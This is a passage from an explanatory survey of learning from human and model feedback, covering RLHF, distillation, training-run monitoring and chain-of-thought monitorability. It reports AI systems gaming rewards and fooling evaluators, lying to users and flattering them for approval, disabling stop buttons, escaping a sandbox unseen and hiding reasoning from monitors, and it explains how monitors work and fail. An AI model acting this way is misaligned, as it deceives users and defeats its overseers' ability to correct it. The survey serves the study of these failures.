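where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the policy before reinforcement learning. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, grows as the new policy's probabilities move away from the old ones. It's there because the reward model has only seen responses from earlier policies, so its scores become guesses once the writing changes too much.

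This couples people and the model more loosely than Crayons or HIL-SERL does. A contractor who chooses one response over another never sees the model change as a result. If the policy develops a bad behavior partway through reinforcement learning, it gets no human feedback on that behavior until someone collects another batch of comparisons.

### Fresh responses or old ones

Developers can shorten the feedback loop by collecting those batches more often. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) retrained Anthropic's reward model and policy roughly once a week. Crowdworkers chatted with each new policy and picked the better of two responses at each turn. The early comparisons had contained few very good responses, so the reward model was poor at telling good responses from better ones. In a controlled test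 with equal numbers of comparisons, people preferred the policy whose reward model had trained partly on the newer data.

Other methods go the opposite way and do without new responses altogether. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy straight from a fixed set of comparisons by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right),$$

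where $y_w$ is the response that people preferred, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes likelier relative to the rejected one. This is cheap and stable, but the current policy might never write either response.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* and found that the online versions, which kept generating new responses, did clearly better. Using larger networks didn't remove the gap. The offline policies became good at identifying the better of two responses, but they wrote worse responses than the online ones. Bagnell's driving policy had similarly driven badly despite doing well in tests.

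In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin and colleagues tested how fresh the responses have to be. They let the model that generated the responses fall behind the model in training and updated it only periodically. On both maths problems and open-ended instructions, this did about as well as updating it at every step, and both methods did much better than offline training. Bai and colleagues' weekly schedule may therefore have hurt performance less than it seems, although a week of human labelling is a very different delay from a few dozen training steps.

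In these later "online" experiments, a model judged the responses instead of people, because a training run can go through thousands of responses in the time a person takes to read a few. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), a language model supplied the comparisons for harmlessness by choosing which of two responses better fitted a written principle, while people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. *Lecture 7* of the RLHF Book's post-training course describes synthetic data as having replaced or expanded much of the pipeline, and includes rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a particular prompt. Someone has to decide what belongs in the principles and rubrics, and a mistake there affects every response the model grades.

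### A stronger model as the teacher

A model acting as judge can score every token of a response. In on-policy distillation, a stronger "teacher" model does this for responses written by a smaller "student" model. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, names DAgger as an inspiration. In both methods, the learner's actions determine which states it reaches, and the expert gives feedback on them. Ordinary distillation, by contrast, is behaviour cloning on text the teacher wrote, so it suffers from compounding errors.

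*Miles v0.1* (2026), a description of a training system, sets out the steps. The student generates a response. The teacher doesn't write anything, and only computes how likely it would have been to choose each token that the student chose. The score for token $y_t$ is the difference

$$r_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $y_{<t}$ is the student's text up to that point. If the student gave a token a probability of 60% and the teacher would have given it 6%, the score is −2.3 and training makes the token less likely. If the student gave it 30% and the teacher 90%, the score is +1.1.

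The average of this score over the tokens the student might choose is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, which is zero when student and teacher agree completely. Minimising this divergence tends to concentrate the student's probability on one of the teacher's ways of continuing instead of spreading it over several. This avoids the kind of averaging that steers a cloned policy into an obstacle.

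The scores also help with credit assignment. In an example from Thinking Machines, a student model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher gives the heaviest penalties to the tokens that begin the misleading phrases. It barely penalizes the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the reasoning before it.

Like TAMER, the usual version considers only immediate feedback. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) distinguishes it from a version that works on whole sequences, which amounts to reinforcement learning with the teacher's scores as rewards. Thinking Machines set the discount factor to 0 and found that higher values didn't help in practice. Using only immediate feedback also makes it possible to cut responses short during training. *Flash-OPD* (2026) points out that a token's score doesn't depend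 on anything written after it, so all the feedback up to the cut is kept. A robot rewarded only when the plug connects would get no reward from an attempt cut short before then.

In Li and Zhang's analysis of interactive imitation, the case for asking an expert depended on how much effort a live answer takes compared with one demonstrated step. When the expert is a language model, the live answer can take less. The teacher can score a whole response in a single pass, but to demonstrate one it has to generate the tokens in sequence, and it is larger than the student, so each pass takes more compute. This may be the main reason the DAgger idea has spread further among language models than among robots.

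The best-known figures come from the technical report on Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, which Thinking Machines reproduce. All three rows concern a model with 8 billion parameters:

| Training | AIME'24 (competition maths) | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the teacher's text | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
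| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave a better result on both tests with a tenth of the computing. The 6.8-point gap on AIME'24 is only about two of the test's 30 problems, but the difference in computing is hard to dismiss. The figures leave out the computing used to train the teacher, which has to exist before distillation can begin.

In Thinking Machines' own attempt, a model trained on 400,000 solutions from another model scored 60% on AIME'24. On-policy distillation with about 77,000 prompts then raised its score to 70%. Thinking Machines estimates that reaching 70% by imitation alone would have taken 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computing, depending on whether generating the solutions is counted. The 2 million is extrapolated from a trend, so the saving is less certain than the score.

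Developers adopted the method quickly. According to *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026), the developers of the coding model KAT-Coder-V2 used it to combine five specialised models into one, and extended the pipeline to agents that work on whole code repositories. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) applies the method earlier in training. The student continues ordinary text for up to 512 tokens and the teacher scores the continuation, so no one has to supply a correct answer or a test.

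On-policy distillation is limited by its design. The student mostly learns to be like the teacher, including where the teacher is wrong. The student must also already produce the right tokens sometimes, which is why training usually starts with imitation. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) questions whether the method will extend to long horizons. One plausible reason is that a teacher's scores mean little deep into confused reasoning that the teacher would never have started. DAgger had a similar problem with the simulated humanoid.

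A model can even teach itself, if a copy that sees a worked solution trains a copy that doesn't. This sometimes saves a lot of computing, but it can make models worse at long reasoning. The student may lack information that its teacher uses, like the network that couldn't sense the plug catching.

On-policy distillation uses on-policy data, as robot teaching did, but a teacher model responds to it instead of a person. The Thinking Machines run used four responses per prompt, or about 308,000 in total. A person spending one minute on each would have needed more than 5,000 hours and would have produced one judgement per response, while the teacher model produced one per token.

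### Corrections from people at work

Some people respond to a model's individual decisions anyway, in the course of their own work. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, described in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) how it trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts the suggestion with a key press or carries on typing. Cursor gives the example of a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

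$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best by speaking up only when the chance is above 25%.

The algorithm needs reactions to the current policy's suggestions, so Cursor has to send out a new version before each update. At the time, releasing a version and collecting the next set of reactions took one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

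The delay is short for a language model, but the teaching is unusual. Each programmer's key press is one of a great many, so the next version would have been much the same without it. The Wekinator's users adapted their behaviour to the learner, but programmers have no reason to do so and may not think of themselves as teaching. A key press also records what looked right at a glance, so a model could learn to please people instead of helping them.

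A user's edits to a draft contain more information than an acceptance. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preferences from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) had a model compare its draft of an email or summary with the user's edited version and write down what the user seemed to want, such as a shorter or more playful style. The model looked up these notes the next time it wrote something similar. Because the preferences were stored as text and the model's parameters never changed, the user could read and correct them. However, the user in the experiments was another language model with a fixed set of preferences, and real people edit less consistently.

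People have mostly judged agents that take many steps by their end results. WebGPT (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) answered questions by searching the web and quoting pages. People demonstrated about 6,000 searches in the text-based browser that the model used, then made some 21,500 comparisons between finished answers with their quotations. They did not have to judge individual clicks. The best version generated 64 answers and kept the one scored highest by a reward model trained on those comparisons. People preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, so the comparisons made it slightly better than imitation alone could have.

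*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) shows that judging each step of a solution can improve a reward model, but takes a lot of human labelling. People labelled about 800,000 individual steps in solutions to maths problems. A reward model trained on these labels then picked the best of many candidate solutions and was right on 78.2% of a set of test problems, compared with 72.4% for a model trained only on whether final answers were correct. The two models had different training data, which may account for part of the gap. In a smaller experiment, labelling mainly the wrong solutions that looked most convincing made each label about 2.6 times as effective. The fleet supervisors in the earlier robot experiments also had to choose where to direct their attention.

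### When a program can check the answer

Later models got much further in mathematics and programming without step labels. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which started from a model that had only learned to predict text. It practised on problems with known answers and on code with tests. It was rewarded for correct answers and for keeping to a set format, and no one judged its reasoning or gave it examples of reasoning. Its score on AIME'24 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Proof checkers make similar training possible in formal mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof practised on tens of millions of formal statements while the program Lean checked its proofs. In 2024 it was part of a system that reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

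This is a serious objection to any general claim that long sequences of decisions need a person's responses. The same conditions made Go learnable without people. A single pass or fail carries little information, so learning from it takes more computing, like the 17,920 GPU hours in the Qwen3 comparison. Developers evidently find that cheaper than paying people to label reasoning.

Training of this kind only partly carries over to other tasks. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes a common pipeline in which a model first imitates long worked solutions and then practises with checkable rewards. It cites one study in which such practice on mathematics transferred to other fields better than imitation did, and another in which the transfer was uneven and rarer tasks needed their own training data. Many real tasks have no check at all. DeepSeek also ran into this problem when R1-Zero's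 reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read, so it added readable examples and preference training for the released model.

### What people still decide

When a program grades the attempts, people choose the tasks and the graders. Microsoft AI (2026), describing its model MAI-Thinking-1, explains that the earlier stages of training give a model knowledge but don't specify how it should behave, solve long tasks or allocate its computing. Reinforcement learning has to determine these through the chosen tasks and graders. A task with its tools and grader is called an environment, and a frontier model trains on a great many of them.

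Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a concrete example of this work. In February 2026, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, staff noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also earning a reward meant for honesty by adding too many caveats. Staff returned to a checkpoint from before it had learned these behaviors, discarding three days of training, and changed the environments before continuing. A robot operator who wants to withdraw a bad correction needs a similar way to undo training.

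By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. Automated reviewers flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to review each flag, which created a backlog. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from broken tasks to rewards a model could collect by cheating. It reinstated them only once they were fixed. It also found that some of its human reviewers had dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer.

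People's limited attention is still a bottleneck, but it now goes to judging environments rather than correcting a robot's actions. One wrong ruling on an environment can affect every attempt a model makes there, whereas a robot operator's wrong correction affects a few dozen steps. Some people misjudged the flags even though they had a reason to look at them closely.

People also decide when to pause training. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The pause followed a break-in by its agents to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold while staff looked for evidence of good behaviour in smaller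 runs.

### Keeping watch over a training run

Models write too much in training for people to read it all. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, after Claude models had gained access to outside systems during security tests. A simple first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. A person working full time at one transcript a minute would have needed more than 75 years to review them.

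The scan found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. An earlier search of 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four because the software that selected the transcripts left out the set containing it. People can't tell from a sample of transcripts what it omits, just as they can't tell from a summary of a robot's best clips.

OpenAI now monitors its runs while they are under way. Small classifiers check the network's internal activity at every token. When one is triggered, the case goes to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the tool actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system surfaces something. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they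 can't. The company requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning with tools on models at or above a set level of capability. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors.

This resembles robot-gated teaching, except that the alert is a reason to pause rather than to demonstrate something better. Feeding the alerts into the reward would be risky because the model could learn to evade the monitor instead of avoiding the behaviour. Anthropic says it modified the classifier for its own training environments to avoid encouraging this.

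Developers also compare snapshots of a model from different points in training. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes a comparison made with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. Between an early snapshot and the final model, features related to fake or suspicious content became more active on tests of misbehaviour. The model also wrote more often that it was being tested. When the researchers suppressed the related internal activity, misbehaviour could increase, though never above the level of the previous models. A learning curve on those tests would therefore have combined the effects of better conduct and greater awareness of being tested.

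### Reading the reasoning

Most current monitoring relies at least partly on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. For example, an agent may write that it plans to edit the tests because the code won't pass them. People teaching robots had no such record, so they had to guess why an arm moved left.

A model's chain of thought is useful only as long as training doesn't shape it to look good. Anthropic tries not to reward models based on their chain of thought, out of concern that they would learn to hide their reasoning, but it has failed several times. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes these cases. In the largest, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected three models and went unnoticed for a long time.

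Even without such accidents, the method seems to be getting weaker. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on tests of models before their release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

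凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving a specified topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models do this without being told to.

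In another test, models were asked to escape from a simulated sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of cases, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all its test runs. The version tested had its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

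Findings have shifted on whether reinforcement learning itself causes the decline, which matters for training. OpenAI's earlier *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found no meaningful harm from reinforcement learning at the scale of the time. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models had little control over what their reasoning revealed, and that further training after the initial stage quickly reduced that control. In November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase this control. The two results on control don't necessarily conflict, because the effect probably depends on what a particular run rewards.

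Wang and colleagues trace the other half of the problem to the stage before reinforcement learning. Models that predict text better after their initial training also solve more problems without written reasoning, and some changes to the network's design have the same effect. Both measures are imperfect stand-ins for how well a monitor would do. But if they are right, more careful reinforcement learning can't fully preserve the method, because developers are trying to improve prediction.

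In its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the same release, argues that OpenAI has no promising backup. This slightly overstates the problem, because classifiers already check the network's internal activity at every token. But those classifiers only flag suspected problems, and the automated investigators that follow up still depend on the model's actions and whatever reasoning it has written down.

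## What goes wrong when the model and its teacher influence each other?

Training strengthens whatever raises the teacher's feedback. Usually that is better work, but sometimes the learner can raise the feedback in an easier way.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example in which people compared video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using the method that Christiano and colleagues had developed. The hand instead learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was grasping.

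A single camera view gives few clues to depth, so a hand grasping a ball can look nearly the same as one hovering in front of it. Hovering is easier than grasping, so a policy that starts with random movements is likely to find it sooner. Evaluators who couldn't see the difference preferred hovering to clips where the hand missed, and the reward model learned to score it highly. The policy didn't need any information about the evaluators or their camera.

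OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge, but it gave no figures for the improvement. Collecting comparisons throughout training, which helped with the endless Pong rallies, would probably not have been enough, because the new clips would have come from the same camera. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance of a random answer, and random mistakes cancel out over hundreds of comparisons. But people who watch the same misleading view tend to make the same mistake, so asking more of them wouldn't have helped much either. A second camera, or a check on whether the object leaves the table, would probably have worked as well as the lines.

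### When interruptions bias learning

A learner can also draw the wrong lesson when a person stops it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to switch the robot off and bring it in, so it gets no reward. Carrying therefore averages only 0.5, and the robot can learn to stay indoors and sort.

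Suppose the robot does one job a day and there is no discounting. Going outside earns 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 it earns indoors, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the person only wanted to keep it dry. In other cases, a learner can increase its reward by preventing the interruption. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes an agent that learns during training to go out of its way to disable its stop button and then return to where it earns rewards.

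Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's action instead of a feature of the world. Whether this removes the bias depends on how the algorithm estimates values. Q-learning values a step by the best action available next, as in the relation for $Q(s,a)$ in the connector example. A similar algorithm, Sarsa, uses the action that the agent actually takes next. Their targets are

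$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \quad\text{and}\quad r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}}).$$

Walking outside earns the robot 0. Its next action is either carrying a box, worth 1, or the forced shutdown, worth 0:

| Algorithm | Value of going outside | Value of sorting | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The larger of 1 and 0, which is 1 | 0.6 | To go outside |
| Sarsa | The average of 1 and 0, which is 0.5 | 0.6 | To stay indoors |

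Sarsa becomes safe to interrupt if, during an interruption, its learning update uses an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the override imposed. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and this modified Sarsa both learn the policy that would be best without interruptions, provided that there are finitely many states and the agent can still explore them all. Interruptions therefore can't happen every time at the start of training. The proof applies in the limit of infinite training, so it guarantees little about a robot arm that trains for two hours.

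*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea on a small grid. On its way to a goal, the agent had to cross a square where it had a 50% chance of being stuck for the rest of the attempt. It could take a detour to press a button that switched this interruption off. A2C, an on-policy algorithm, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, an off-policy relative of Q-learning, didn't. For Rainbow, the program had to record the action the override imposed, not the one the agent proposed. If the warehouse computer recorded each shutdown as "carry box", carrying would appear to be worth only 0.5.

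Langlois and Everitt (2021) show in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that the distinction between off-policy and on-policy algorithms doesn't determine which are safe to interrupt. One on-policy version of Sarsa ignores overrides just as Q-learning does, while methods that simply search for the policy with the highest total reward have an incentive to avoid them. But an agent that ignores overrides, learning as if its chosen actions always go through, won't learn to avoid damaging its own motors.

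Software supervisors can also be vulnerable. Langlois and Everitt mention an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which the agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a program that had learned to block dangerous actions. Researchers are still working on overrides, including for drones in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026).

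Among the robot-teaching methods, HIL-SERL stores the operator's own actions and estimates each step's value from the move its current policy would make next. Langlois and Everitt's analysis therefore suggests that takeovers should cause little bias of this kind. RLIF, by contrast, deliberately penalises the step before a takeover. This makes sense when the operator objects to the arm's behaviour, but in the warehouse the person intervened because of the rain. RLIF's penalty could also teach the arm to hide a bad grip from the camera.

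### When the learner can steer its own goal

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is correct and fixed. An agent that learns its reward from people while acting on it may be able to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Being a banker would earn a reward of 10 and being a doctor a reward of 1, but only if that career is the "right" one, and the child accepts the first answer as final.

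If a child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask. Suppose the child gets 10 points if its goal is to be a banker and 1 if its goal is to be a doctor, but loses 1 point for asking its mother. It still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1, even though losing that point is a waste whichever career is right.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the agent can't change, on average, which reward it ends up with. If $h$ is the history of an attempt and $R$ the reward function learned from it, then

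$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid h]$$

has to be the same for every policy $\pi$. The child's process fails this test, because asking the mother always leads to one reward and asking the father to the other.

Even an unriggable process can go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded for the other side's win instead. Either way, it has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a White win and a 50% chance of being rewarded for a Black win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition. A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward depends only on facts about the world, and the agent's questions only reveal those facts.

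They tested the career example on a small grid. The money, the stethoscope and the father were each one square from the agent, in different directions, and the mother was two squares away. Each move cost 0.1. An ordinary agent used whichever answer it heard first. A second, "counterfactual" agent used the answer the mother would have given if it had gone straight to her, whether or not it actually asked. The researchers counted the mother's answer as correct:

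| What the agent knows beforehand | What the ordinary agent learns to do | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Ask nobody and take the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either | Ask the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but it doesn't know on what | Ask the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

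In the second row, the agent avoids asking a question whose answer it can already predict. Until it asks, it counts each career as half right, so the money is worth 5 points, but the money would be worth nothing once a parent answered "doctor".

This kind of steering requires an agent that plans for how its own goal will change. In Christiano and colleagues' method, the policy only maximises the current reward model's score, and a separate process picks the clips that people compare. The hand still learned to mislead its evaluators because their mistaken answers were enough to reinforce the trick. A robot that decides when to request feedback and learns from the long-run results of those decisions would be more like the child.

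The counterfactual method worked on the grid, but it needs a default way of asking, and designers have to define in advance what counts as asking and what counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it is almost certainly riggable. Most interactive teaching allows this, so designers probably have to give up some flexibility if they want protection against rigging.

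### Treating the person as a source of information

Another approach is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. Christiano and colleagues describe it as a game in which a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward. The robot doesn't know that reward, so it treats the person's actions as evidence about it. If the robot can't change the person's goal, the learning is uninfluenceable, and tricking the person into approval would only give the robot worse evidence.

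Uncertainty about the goal also gives the robot a reason to accept interruptions, and Leike and colleagues list it among the proposed solutions to the off-switch problem. Suppose the robot arm estimates an 80% chance that pushing the plug harder has a value of 1 to the operator and a 20% chance that it bends a pin, which has a value of −2. Pushing regardless has an expected value of $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$. If the operator knows which case it is and can stop the arm before it bends a pin, the expected value rises to 0.8, so the arm does better by leaving the stop button alone.

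This depends on the operator's judgement. If the operator makes the wrong decision with probability $q$, the value of allowing the interruption is

$$0.8(1-q) - 0.4q = 0.8 - 1.2q,$$

which is better than pushing regardless only if $q$ is below one third. It also depends on the arm's uncertainty. If the arm were certain that pushing was worth 1, any chance of a mistaken stop would make the button a disadvantage. The protection is therefore weakest when the arm is confident and wrong.

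The robot also needs an accurate model of how the person judges. Christiano and colleagues call their method an instance of the assistance-game framework, with a person who can only state preferences. But their formula assumes that people's answers reflect the true reward apart from random mistakes, so approval of a hovering hand counts as evidence that hovering is good. A better model would account for the camera not showing depth, but someone has to know about that limitation to build it in.

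The argument also assumes that the person's goal stays fixed, which is doubtful when the learner is a chatbot that can influence what people want.

### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. After each round of conversations, training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and the new version then talked to more users.

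The model had already been through safety training, and at the start it behaved well almost everywhere. Within a few rounds, it learned harmful ways to get better ratings. In one task, it tried to book a trip for the user, but the booking tool always returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another task, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, and the model learned to give it.

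Few real users would reward all of this, so Williams and colleagues also tested a population in which only 2% were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It identified the gameable users from clues in their backgrounds, even when the background didn't say that a user was gullible.

Average approval ratings can easily hide the fact that a model manipulates a few users. Suppose sensible advice pleases everyone except the 2% who are vulnerable to manipulation. A model that always gives sensible advice gets 98% approval. If it instead manipulates those 2% and still advises everyone else sensibly, it gets 100%, which the operator of the service would see as a small improvement.

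Williams and colleagues tried several safeguards:

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| Mixing in data from standard safety training, up to 75% of the total | Reduced the harm very little, but improved scores on safety tests |
| Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data | Often helped; in the booking task, the model stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking |
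| Standard tests for flattery and toxic language | Often showed no change, and none at all when 2% of users were gameable |
| Having a model judge replies to the kinds of prompts used in training | Could recognise open encouragement of harm, but often missed subtler steering |

The second result resembles the hand's behavior before the white lines were added. The filter removed lies, but the model could still avoid bad ratings in a subtler way. Reading the model's reasoning wasn't a dependable safeguard either. When Williams and colleagues had the trained model reason before it answered, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even though its training had never used written reasoning.

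All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one of the four tasks was unrealistic. They cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which training on feedback led models to convince real evaluators that wrong answers were right. Independent raters have one advantage over users, which is that the model usually knows nothing about the particular person who will rate it. It can't adapt to that person's weaknesses, though it can still learn what fools most people.

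### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, flatter people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company said, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the changes weakened its main reward signal. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

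*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's tests before release missed the flattery. Some human testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but users in trials had rated it well, and OpenAI released it. The trials were not an independent check, because they measured much the same approval that the training had rewarded. The testers' doubts were better evidence, and OpenAI gave them too little weight.

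OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Delayed judgement should help when users discover the truth later, as when a traveller finds that there is no booking. But a model that learns to maximise long-term approval also has more time to change what the user approves of. Williams and colleagues trained models over conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training, so the experiment doesn't settle whether training for longer-term approval is safer.

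The problem also occurs when a program gives the reward, as when Claude Mythos Preview earned a reward for honesty by adding too many caveats.

### How the learner changes its teacher

Learners also influence teachers even when no reward encourages it. Some Wekinator users, for instance, settled for gestures that the model could learn. An operator who wants a smooth insertion in the morning may by the afternoon accept one that scrapes the rim. The arm's scores then rise even if the arm hasn't improved.

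Many algorithms can't account for this. Baraka and colleagues point out that these algorithms treat teachers as static and reliable, although people get tired or frustrated and change how they teach. *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* (Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2023) adds that it may be wrong to assume that feedback is independent of the robot's current policy, as the scores for the virtual dog also suggest. If an operator rejects a scrape in the first hour and approves the same scrape in the third, the algorithm can't determine whether the operator is tired, has lowered their standards or has learned that scrapes are harmless.

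Baraka and colleagues recommend research on better interfaces, robots that show what they have learned, and algorithms that adapt to changes in teaching. A simpler precaution would be to write down the standard, such as a maximum force on the plug, before training. Someone who hasn't watched the training could also rate early and late attempts in random order. If the operator's scores rise and the independent rater's don't, the operator's standard has probably changed.

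In one experiment, correcting a system lowered people's trust in it. Clips of a driving policy's critical moments, by contrast, made people more comfortable with the policy even though it failed in simple traffic. Baraka and colleagues suggest that robots should model what people believe about the robots' abilities, so that the robots can correct false impressions. An operator can correct a false impression most directly by watching what the robot does without help.

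### Rescues that hide a weak policy

On the ring task, HG-DAgger succeeded in every training attempt, but its finished policy succeeded 57% of the time without help. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 88% of training attempts, and its finished policy succeeded 73% of the time without help. Someone who compared the two by their training results would have chosen the weaker policy.

An operator's rescues can hide a model's progress as well as its weakness. If the plug-inserting arm succeeds alone in 60% of attempts and the operator rescues 95% of the rest, the success rate with help is 98%. If the arm improves to 80% alone, the rate with help rises only to 99%.

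A learner can also come to depend on rescues. Suppose a slow approach to the socket succeeds 90% of the time, while a fast one succeeds 60% of the time alone but 96% with an operator ready to step in. An algorithm such as Sarsa, which learns from what actually happens next, will prefer the fast approach and then fail in 40% of attempts once the operator leaves. This is the reverse of the warehouse problem, where the learner avoids interruptions. Langlois and Everitt give the example of a supervisor who keeps a car on the road during training but won't be there afterwards.

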